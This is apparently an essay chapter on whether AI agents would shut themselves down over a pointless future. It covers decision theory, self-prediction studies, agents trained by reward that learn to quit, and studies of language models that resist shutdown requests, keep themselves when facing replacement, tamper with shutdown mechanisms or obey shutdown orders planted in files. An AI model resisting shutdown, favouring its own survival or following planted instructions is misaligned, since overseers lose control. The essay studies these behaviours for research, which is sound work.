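This equation requires only that satisfaction stay the same every day, whether at 0, 7 or −1,000. The goal can't rank *Work* above *Stop*, because the agent's actions don't appear in it. Foresight doesn't help, because there is no independent fact about future satisfaction for the forecast to match. Whether the agent expected bliss or misery, it would feel what it expected, so either forecast would be correct.

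A planned shutdown would determine the agent's level of satisfaction, but only because the value of being off is set separately. If being off is worth 0 and the agent will stop on day ten, its satisfaction is 0 on day nine, therefore also on day eight, and so on back to today. Stopping today then scores the same as stopping on day ten.

Now suppose the agent also gets some satisfaction r from each day's work, and tomorrow's satisfaction counts for nine-tenths as much as today's:

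s<sub>t</sub> = r + 0.9 × s<sub>t+1</sub>

If the water-plant controller runs indefinitely and cleans 0.6 of a tank a day on average, r is 0.6. A constant level s must satisfy s = 0.6 + 0.9s, so 0.1s = 0.6 and the only solution is s = 6. An agent can start with a wild guess and approach this answer by repeatedly putting its latest guess into the right-hand side. A guess of 100 becomes 90.6, then 82.14, and its error shrinks by a tenth each time. In the purely circular version, a guess of 100 stays at 100.

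Satisfaction levels that change from day to day can also fit the equation. For example, satisfaction could be 7 today, 7.11 tomorrow and 7.23 the day after, with each day's extra satisfaction coming from the expectation of even more later. The controller can rule this sequence out because it passes 10 in about two weeks, and even a clean tank every day would be worth only 10.

The discount matters as much as the outside term. Without the discount, the equation for a constant level is s = 0.6 + s, which has no solution. A fixed end date would also avoid this problem, as it did for the controller with ten days left. With the discount but no outside term, the equation is s = 0.9s, whose only constant solution is 0, whatever the agent does.

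Self-reference in a goal is therefore harmless if the chain of references leads to something besides the agent's opinion of itself, and if the chain ends or its later links count for less. The three value functions that Everitt and colleagues compared all meet both conditions. So does Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion, as long as compassion means caring about others and not just wanting to be compassionate.

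### Predicting a choice while making it

The controller's formula for expected utility uses P(o | a), the probability of an outcome given an action, but not the probability that the controller will take the action. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that any adequate model of a decision must leave out the decision maker's probabilities for its own acts.

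One of his reasons was that these probabilities play no part in the decision, because the decision maker picks the act it likes most, however likely it thought that act was. The other was that the odds people accept normally reveal their probabilities, but not when they bet on their own acts. Suppose working is worth 6 to the controller and stopping is worth 0. If a bet costs 3 and pays 10 if the controller stops, it would gain 7 by taking the bet and stopping, so it would do that. If the bet costs 0.3 and pays 1, it would gain only 0.7, so it would refuse the bet and work. The odds are the same in both cases, so its willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain.

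Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, took the betting argument further. The controller should be willing to pay any price up to 1 for a bet that pays 1 if it works, because it can buy the bet and then work. If betting prices measure belief, it must be certain that it will work. Stopping is then no longer a serious possibility, so a rule for choosing between working and stopping has nothing to rule out. Levi granted that an agent could attach probabilities to its options without contradicting itself, but thought those probabilities would be useless for deciding.

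In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz objected that an agent with any doubt about whether it would follow through should hesitate to pay the full price. Levi replied that the agent in his example controls both the bet and the act, which rules out that doubt.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects the link between betting and belief. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he imagines he would still be awake at 5 a.m. The bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure, and so does a bet on one's own choice. He also points out that someone can be sure they will choose rationally and still have to work out which option is rational.

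Hájek thought that probabilities for one's own options could drive deliberation. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, an agent starts undecided and calculates the expected utility of each option. It raises its probability of taking the options that have a higher expected utility than its present state of indecision, and repeats both steps until one option has a probability close to 1.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) thought that part of this dispute was about words. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch. While she thinks it over, 75% is no longer her opinion, and she hasn't formed a new one. On their account, an agent that is deciding what to do suspends its probability for its own act in the same way. The old figure may still be in its memory, and whether to call that a probability is a choice of wording.

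A machine's memory can hold any number its designers choose, so how the number affects the decision seems to matter more than the number itself. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that a decision also gives someone a view of their own future, but that view rests on reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely. A controller that worked only because it had predicted it would work would have no such reason, and would be in the same position as the agent that is satisfied because it expects to be.

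Both sides allow predictions of later choices. Spohn, for example, said he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, which makes sense as a prediction until he has to decide whether to put them on. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also concluded that the principle is best restricted to actions the agent can perform now. Rabinowicz noted that someone facing a series of decisions may need to predict the later ones, and may do so by assuming they will be rational. An agent deciding whether to shut down is in this position because the value of continuing to run depends on what it will do later.

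### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own program can get even an easy choice wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent knows its own program, searches for proofs of how much each action would get it, and takes the action with the higher proven amount. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

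The trouble comes from what "if" means in elementary logic, as it did for the machine that switched itself off to keep cool. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Then:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P.
2. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
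3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true too.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, applies here. If you can prove that a proof of some statement would imply that the statement is true, then you can prove the statement. The agent can follow the five steps above, so it can prove P, and it takes the $5. P is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10.

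The same argument applies to shutdown. Let P be "if the controller stops, it scores 0, and if it works, it scores −1". A controller of this design could find a proof of P and switch itself off, although it could have cleaned six tanks. It could also find an equally worthless proof that stopping scores −1, and go to work. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first, so its shutdown would be no evidence that the work was pointless.

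Looking for short proofs first doesn't help, because the misleading proofs can be short too. A little uncertainty may not solve the problem either, although some people hope it would. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that is 95% certain it faces this choice can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes how an adversary could exploit an agent that acts on any proof about its own behaviour. If such an agent finds a proof that it will take some action, it takes that action. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists for whichever action the adversary wants. The remedy is an agent that would act contrary to any such proof. Given a choice between $5 and $10, it would take the $10 if it found a proof that it would take the $5. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which can't happen if the agent's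 logic is sound, so the agent never finds such a proof and never has to act against one.

An agent that uses probabilities can run into a related problem. The usual formula for P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given action a, divides by P(a), the agent's probability of taking the action. If a controller is certain that it won't choose to work, P(a) for working is 0, and the formula can't be used to calculate what working would achieve. The controller can avoid this by calculating the result of each action from a model of the pumps and tanks, without using its prediction of which action it will take.

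### What an agent can't know about itself

Suppose a program forecasts whether the controller will work or stop, and the controller reads the forecast before it acts. How many forecasts could be correct depends on how the controller responds:

| The controller's response | Forecasts that would be correct |
|---|---|
| It works whatever the forecast | "Work" |
| It does whatever the forecast predicts | "Work" and "stop" |
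| It does the opposite of what the forecast predicts | None |

The obedient controller has the same problem as the agent with circular satisfaction, because its rule doesn't settle which forecast is right. The contrary controller illustrates a *diagonal argument*. Given any forecasting program, an engineer could build a controller that runs the program on itself and does the opposite. So no program can correctly forecast every possible agent if the agents can read its output. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) similarly claims that someone with full information about a free agent and its situation can't always predict what it will do, even if the agent doesn't decide at random.

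Despite this limit, a forecaster can be right about the contrary controller every time if it hides its answer from the controller. An agent can't so easily hide a forecast from itself, but an agent that wants clean tanks has no reason to defy its own forecasts. Its forecast and its decision can agree because both follow from the value of the work.

An agent might also try to predict itself by running a complete copy of itself, but the copy would have to run another copy, and so on without end. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes programs that avoid this loop. Each cooperates if it can find a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate, so neither has to simulate the other. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited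 length, both programs find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem also leads the agent in the $5 case to take the $5, but here it produces a good result.

Self-reference also limits how far an agent can trust its own reasoning. Suppose an agent can prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the agent can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove every statement, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

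The same difficulty affects an agent that wants to prove its successor reliable before handing over control. Hibbard describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result that an agent can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. In a long line of successors, each could therefore prove less than the one before. Hibbard doubts that proof is the right standard, because an agent's memory and observations are only probably accurate, so its proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than its statistics. In practice, an agent deciding whether to keep running needs only a good estimate of what it will do in the future.

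### A wrong forecast that nothing tests

A *self-confirming forecast* is an agent's forecast about itself that is never refuted, because acting on it prevents the agent from testing it. For example, a job might take two days, with the agent losing 0.2 each day it works and gaining 1 on completion. An agent that does the whole job has a net gain of 0.6.

If the agent is sure that it will quit tomorrow, it would lose 0.2 and gain nothing by working today. Stopping today would give it 0, so it stops.

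But if the agent had worked today, it would have faced a choice tomorrow between quitting for 0 and finishing for 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and it would have finished. Its belief "if I work today, I will quit tomorrow" was therefore false. The agent will never find out, because it observes only that it isn't working on the second day, as it expected.

The agent doesn't need much confidence to avoid this mistake. If it thinks it will finish with probability q, working today is worth −0.2 + 0.8q, which is above 0 when q is above 0.25. An agent that gives itself a 30% chance starts the job and discovers that it finishes, while one that gives itself 20% never starts, so it never finds out that it would have finished. Errors in the other direction don't last as long, because an agent that overestimates its persistence starts jobs, abandons them and can see that it was wrong.

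The agent can correct the error without any experiment by reasoning backwards from the last day. Tomorrow, after one day's work, finishing would be worth 0.8 and not finishing would be worth 0, so the agent concludes that it would finish. Working today is therefore worth 0.6. This is the kind of reliance on future rationality that Rabinowicz described, and it requires the agent to know that tomorrow it will have the same goal and calculate correctly.

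But if a fault really will make the agent quit tomorrow, stopping today leaves it 0.2 better off. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) considers people in this position. It argues that they may sometimes use such predictions when deciding, but that what they would do if they were fully rational and strong-willed still carries some weight. The agent can check its forecast against what it would do at its best. If the two differ, it should be able to say what will go wrong.

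Exploration works even for an agent that can't reason this way. Suppose the agent's estimate of 20% has the weight of five past jobs, of which it finished one. If it ignores its forecast and starts one job in twenty anyway, the first job it tries will be, on average, the twentieth. When it finishes that job, its estimate rises to two in six, or 33%, and it starts every job from then on.

Permanent shutdown removes this remedy. An agent that turns down a job today can try the next one, but an agent that switches itself off because it expects to give up can't run any more experiments, so it has to test that forecast first. Wrongly expecting to give up is the opposite of the error a surviving agent makes, which is to grow ever surer that it is safe because it never observes its own death.

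A far-sighted agent could therefore shut down because of a false belief about itself and never observe any evidence against it. How likely this is depends on how well the agent knows itself.

### How well language models predict themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behavior. They ran nine sets of tests on twelve models and model settings from six companies, covering behaviors such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In one set, a model answered questions on many academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when someone pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its own rate for each subject.

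The predictions were scored by their correlation with the model's behaviour, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly with it and 0 means they are unrelated to it.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
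| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the models' predictions about themselves, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general just as much. Blandfort and Pawar concluded that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of themselves. The most advanced models were better at predicting AI assistants in general, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. Asking about "you" reliably made the answers more flattering. Models estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

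The scores may be low partly because the task was hard. In the tests with tools, a model had to predict how a long interaction would go from the opening situation alone. But models also differed from one another more in these tests than in most others, so there was plenty of model-specific behavior to predict.

Forecasts of success are closer to what the agent with the two-day job needs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, they asked a second agent built on the same model to estimate the chance of success before, during and after the work.

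| Model | Average forecast after the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The forecasts barely distinguished successes from failures. When one success and one failure were picked at random, GPT's forecast after the work was higher for the success about 58% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Its forecasts before the work did slightly better, at 62%, although the agent had less information. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it appeared in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the agent and distracts it from how hard the task was. When they told the agents to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points.

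Kaddour and colleagues also found that all three models lost confidence as they worked through a task, which they call "cold feet". Claude's average forecast of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. But confidence fell by similar amounts whether a task ended in success or failure, so the drop was a poor guide to the outcome. Claude's confidence fell somewhat more on its successes (46 percentage points) than on its failures (38). A 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence in every model it tested on programming tasks.

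### Planning on unreliable forecasts

Suppose an agent used forecasts like Claude's to decide whether to continue a job. It gains 1 if the job succeeds and loses 0.18 for each quarter of the work it does. The true chance of success is 27% throughout.

| Point in the job | Cost still to pay | Value of continuing, by its own forecast | True value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one quarter | 0.54 | 0.58 − 0.54 = 0.04 | 0.27 − 0.54 = −0.27 |
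| After three quarters | 0.18 | 0.17 − 0.18 = −0.01 | 0.27 − 0.18 = 0.09 |

Early in each job, the agent is overconfident and continues when it ought to quit. Three-quarters of the way through, it doubts itself and quits, although by then it ought to finish, so it never completes a job. Experience could correct the early overconfidence, provided the agent keeps a record of its results. The late doubt is self-confirming, because the agent never sees how the abandoned jobs would have ended.

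These models gave their estimates because researchers asked for them, and nobody showed that a model would act on them when deciding whether to stop. Still, judging by these numbers, an agent should be wary of quitting because it feels doubtful halfway through a task. It would do better to use its record on similar tasks or, if it has none, the records of similar agents. In this example, an agent that knew only that 27% of such jobs succeed would make the right choice at both points.

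Developers can also train an agent to forecast better. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models sometimes predicted that behaviour better. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their forecasts partly described the models as they were before training. Developers would have to measure the behaviour again after training and might have to repeat the process several times, with no guarantee that the behaviour would stop changing and the forecasts would match it.

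*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports more success with forecasts of whether an agent will complete its task. At each step, the agent estimates the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, and training rewards it for estimates that match the outcome. The training method already has the agent attempt each task several times, so the outcomes needed to score the forecasts are already available. In several environments, this training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of success or failure.

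Such a signal could tell an agent when giving up is sensible. But once the agent quits whenever its confidence is low, no one can see whether those attempts would have succeeded, so any new error in its low forecasts will go unnoticed. To keep the forecasts accurate, developers would have to make the agent finish some of the attempts it expects to fail.

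## What trained systems do when they can stop

Engineers who train an agent by reward usually run it through *episodes*, separate attempts that end when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. If one of the agent's actions can end the episode, the agent can learn to quit. Agents in simulations commonly do this, and quitting doesn't require a sense of futility.

### Quitting to save points

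Designers often subtract points for every step an agent takes so that it works quickly. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching a door. From five steps away, going to the door scores 5. From twenty steps away, it scores −10, while rolling off a nearby ledge ends the run after two steps with a score of −2. Training then strengthens whatever led the robot off the ledge. Martin and colleagues' theorem about negative rewards describes the same choice for an idealised agent.

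The robot prefers the ledge because its software counts everything after the fall as 0. Programmers often don't notice that they have chosen this value. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that it distorts *imitation learning*. In the kind they studied, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, and a second program, the discriminator, gives each of the agent's moves a number D between 0 and 1. D is higher the more the move looks like the expert's, and a formula turns it into a reward.

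| Reward formula | Possible values | What the agent tends to learn if ending counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | To keep the episode going |
| log D | Never positive | To end the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either sign | To end early while it is still a beginner |

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the first formula with a path that has a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert walks straight from the start to the goal. An agent could instead walk to the halfway point, step back to the start, then walk to the goal. Stepping back earns almost nothing, because the expert never does it, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first step again. With rewards of about 0.30 for the first step and 0.48 for the last, and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06. If the discriminator never changed, pacing between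 the start and the halfway point forever would be worth about 15.

The third formula can reward a move or penalise it. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's moves from an expert's. A move with D = 0.1, for example, earns about −2.2 (using natural logarithms), so the agent often learns to finish early before it learns to imitate the expert.

The sign of the reward can even substitute for the expert's demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues took Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, and fixed the output of an untrained discriminator at 0.5 for every move. Under the first formula, the robot then earned the same small positive reward at every step. It reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a robot trained to copy the expert's moves directly. An observer might have thought Hopper wanted to stay alive. The same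 formula failed completely on tasks that called for speed. A simulated robot arm given 600 human demonstrations didn't learn the task.

They fixed this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for the ended state as well. Ending then becomes valuable if the expert finishes quickly, but not if the expert keeps going. Recordings of the expert therefore determine how much being off is worth, which designers otherwise set by accident.

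*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and argues that rewards that can be either positive or negative overcome both. The beginners who quit under the third formula suggest that such rewards aren't always enough while the ended state still counts as 0.

An algorithm biased toward continuing or toward quitting can look skilled on a task that rewards that bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, therefore uses a pair of tasks in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always quits does very well on the second task and badly on the first.

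These agents did little forecasting. Those in Kostrikov and colleagues' main experiments learned a value function but didn't simulate their futures. They also had no concept of themselves, so the end of an episode could mean no more to them than an end to rewards and penalties.

### The program that paused Tetris

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that played old Nintendo games by looking ahead. A companion program analyzed Murphy's play and picked out numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise as he made progress. The main program then searched for button presses to raise those numbers. It kept about 40 possible continuations of the game, each up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds) long, tested them in the simulated console, and played the ten-frame sequence of button presses with the best prospects.

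In Tetris, the player fits falling blocks into complete rows and loses when the pile reaches the top. Placing a block earned a few points, so the program seems to have piled blocks up as fast as it could. It never completed a row, and just before the next block would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

The program avoided the end of the game and never stopped running, though the pause looks like a machine foreseeing defeat and giving up. Its method chooses a continuation in which nothing happens over one in which the game is lost, if the first scores higher. A paused game probably even scored as slight progress, because a counter for the music kept rising. The program is more like Omohundro's chess robot than like a machine that sees no point in playing.

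In another game, *Bubble Bobble*, the same program paused the game for about a thousand frames, rejecting bad sequences of moves until it found a good one. It then resumed play and killed three monsters.

Murphy saw something closer to idleness while developing the program. "Press no buttons" sometimes filled its entire stock of continuations, because the console's internal counters rose while the program waited. The program had predicted the effect of waiting correctly, but its goal rewarded the passage of time. Murphy fixed this by limiting how common any one sequence could become and by keeping some continuations completely random.

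### Language models told to stop

People can tell language-model agents to stop, so these agents don't have to discover stopping by trial and error. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents comply with such requests. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and noted the response. An agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to find out whether it came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

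Biyani and colleagues tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands), and the sessions came from SWE-chat (real developers working with coding agents). They also ran 300 tests per model on each of the two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, without a signature check. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply.

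| Model | SWE-bench, check available | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, check available | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, check available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
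| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

With the check available, the models nearly always stopped. Without it, most of them ignored the request more often, and Fable 5's rate of ignoring it on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%. An agent that finds an unsigned order mid-task can't tell whether it came from its operator or an attacker. Doubt about the request was also the most common reason models gave for not complying on Terminal-Bench when the check was available, at 38.6%, although models that gave this reason seldom used the check.

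Some models also stop when they shouldn't. Biyani and colleagues planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read as part of their work, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok in 15. Qwen, which complied least often with genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, never stopped for a planted one. So a model's readiness to stop reflects how easily it accepts instructions from any text it reads, and stopping often isn't evidence that it would rather be off.

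Unfinished work seems to explain part of the remaining non-compliance. Between 12% and 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, said the task came first, and another 5% to 14% said the work was nearly finished. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed complying because it had not yet submitted a completed repair.

One of the six wordings was a notice that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This gives a rough test of the explanation, because cancellation removes the reason to continue for an agent that cares only about the task, but not for one that wants to keep running. Non-compliance was lowest for this wording in all three settings. On SWE-chat it was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a bare order to stop. The test is only rough because the cancellation notice, unlike most of the other wordings, didn't order the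 agent to terminate, so an agent that wanted to survive would have had less reason to resist it.

On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% when the shutdown request came near the start of a recording to 6.1% when it came near the end. This better fits an agent that values finishing jobs, which would find it hardest to stop when little work remained, than one that wants as much running time as possible, which would lose most from an early shutdown. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

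None of the named categories of stated reasons was a wish to continue existing, though 8% to 17% of the non-compliant responses were labelled "other". A separate model assigned these labels, and the reason an agent states may not be what caused its behaviour. On SWE-bench, just over half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The scoring also made some agents look more resistant than they were, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

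Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only whether agents obey a request once it arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. The agents' goals also came from their prompts, so the rates don't cover goals a model might have acquired in training.

### Playing the system that faces replacement

Asking a model whether it wants to survive may reveal little more than the answer its developers trained it to give. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistent decisions instead. The study gave 23 models 1,000 invented reports, each comparing an installed AI system with a replacement that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every report twice, once as the installed system and once as the replacement.

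A consistent model would recommend the upgrade both times or reject it both times. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of reports on which the model kept the installed system when it played that system, but recommended the upgrade when it played the replacement. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning, 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat, 20.3% for GPT-5.1-Chat and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models with high rates often brought up switching costs that weren't in the report when they played the installed system, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

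Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the reports as outsiders. The verdicts models gave as the replacement mostly agreed with the ones they gave as outsiders. In the models with the highest rates, however, the verdicts given as the installed system agreed only weakly with the outsider verdicts or tended to contradict them. The researchers concluded that the inconsistency comes mainly from the installed system resisting replacement.

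But a model that argues for whichever side it is given could produce a similar pattern. The replacement has better scores, so a model usually needs to distort the facts only when it argues for the installed system. Researchers could separate advocacy from self-preservation by asking a model to argue for the installed system as its salesman, without telling the model that it is that system.

A sentence added to the prompt changed the self-preservation rate considerably in two versions of Qwen3-30B:

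| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's starting rate varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the smaller differences in its column may be chance. In the standard version, an instruction to accept replacement removed more than half of the effect. Migliarini and colleagues took the remaining 32% as evidence of a robust aim that competes with instructions, but it could also mean the model doesn't reliably follow such instructions.

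More reasoning generally lowered the rate. Turning reasoning on cut it from 85.6% to 41.6% in Qwen3-8B, and raising the reasoning setting from low to high cut it from 69.8% to 37.9% in gpt-oss-20b. If the models were working out that survival serves their goals, as a good planner would according to Bostrom's argument, more reasoning should have raised the rate. It may instead have helped them compare the scores and set the role aside. It may also have helped them notice the test, since telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated lowered its average rate too.

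Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate is ambiguous for another reason. When the researchers addressed it by name and asked whether rivals should replace it, it agreed between 51% and 100% of the time, even for some rivals with lower scores. This could show a readiness to stop, but Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training made it too deferential. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, which looks more like a preference for its own product line than an attempt to survive.

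Behavior caused by conflicting instructions can also look like a wish to continue. Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism before finishing their tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected that the models might have been resolving a conflict between instructions to finish the tasks and to allow shutdown.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from text in which employees defend their jobs and fictional computers plead for their lives, so a model told that it will be replaced may respond as those characters do. Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise similar models with and without such text. Even if a model had learned its preference from stories, it could still act on it, so the behaviour could still be harmful.

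### Leaving a conversation

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes experiments in which models could leave a conversation but nobody told them to. A model could leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering an inserted question about whether it wanted to go. When three openly available models continued real users' conversations, they left 0.28% to 32% of them, depending on the model and the method.

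Ensign and colleagues thought the true range was nearer 0.06% to 7%. Models sometimes left much more often when the earlier replies came from a different model, and the inserted question produced many false exits. The order of the two answers in the question also affected the results, which makes it harder to treat an exit as a settled preference.

To find out why models leave, the researchers examined 8,319 conversations that Qwen2.5-7B had left. They found abusive users, disgusting subjects, harmful requests and users who insisted that they themselves were the assistant. Some models also leave when a user mentions rumours that the model will soon be shut down and asks if it is scared. Up to 13% of the real conversations led to an exit without a refusal, so leaving was not just another way of refusing.

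To try to make models leave, Ensign and colleagues then wrote 1,630 short prompts based on such situations, most of them harmful requests, and tested them on many more models. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available ones.

Qwen sometimes left a conversation after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. It said it no longer trusted itself to provide accurate information. This is the closest behaviour in these studies to an agent stopping because it expects to do badly. But Qwen gave that reason because the researchers asked for one, and models' accounts of themselves are unreliable. It might equally have been imitating a person who leaves after an embarrassing error. The doubt it stated also concerned only that conversation, and it could still have others after leaving.

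In deployed products, the developers' rules partly determine when a model leaves a conversation. Microsoft instructed its Bing chatbot to end tense conversations, and an automated filter could also end them. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, for the sake of the model's welfare. Anthropic instructs Claude to use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone may be at risk of suicide. How often Claude leaves is therefore weak evidence of how often it would leave if the choice were entirely its own.

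Ensign and colleagues note that other developers have added exits for practical reasons. Some exits keep reasoning models from overthinking easy questions, and others save computing time by ending an agent's run once it has failed. An agent that uses one may be right that the task is hopeless, but it can judge that without any view about whether its own existence has a point.

### How to test for pointlessness

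No result here shows a system stopping because it judged its own future pointless. To show that, researchers would have to change what an agent expects from its future, keep everything else the same, and see whether it stops.

Researchers could give an agent a long job and, at regular intervals, let it choose to continue, wait idly, or switch off for good. Nobody would tell it to stop. The researchers would tell it that no copy would take over and that they would never restart it. They would then vary the forecast they gave it of how the job would go, and before each choice they would ask for its own prediction to check whether it believed the forecast.

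| Forecast | Agent that wants the job done | Agent that finds a known future pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing will probably succeed | Continues | Continues |
| Continuing will certainly succeed, with every step described | Continues | Switches off |
| Continuing will certainly fail | Waits or switches off | Switches off |

A forecast of certain success is the most informative test, because the work is still worth doing and only the uncertainty is gone. An agent that shut down after that forecast would be doing what the forum posters predicted. A forecast of certain failure is less informative, because even an agent that wants the job done would have no reason to continue. Including an option to wait lets us distinguish an agent that has nothing worth doing from one that would rather be off.

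Existing studies suggest several controls. Researchers should vary the order of the options and avoid words like "boredom" and "meaning", which could prompt the model to act out a familiar story. They should also ask the same model to choose for another agent in the same position. If it switches off the other agent just as readily, it is judging the job rather than its own future. As in *DERAIL*, some jobs should reward an early exit and others should penalise it, so that researchers can distinguish a model that habitually quits from one that has thought about its prospects.

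Suppose a model switched itself off in 2% of runs when success was likely and in 30% when it was certain. Researchers could then look for the model's internal representation of the forecast and suppress it, as Anthropic's researchers did with a model's representation of its grader. If the rate fell to about 2% and the model could still do the job, the forecast had probably caused the additional shutdowns.
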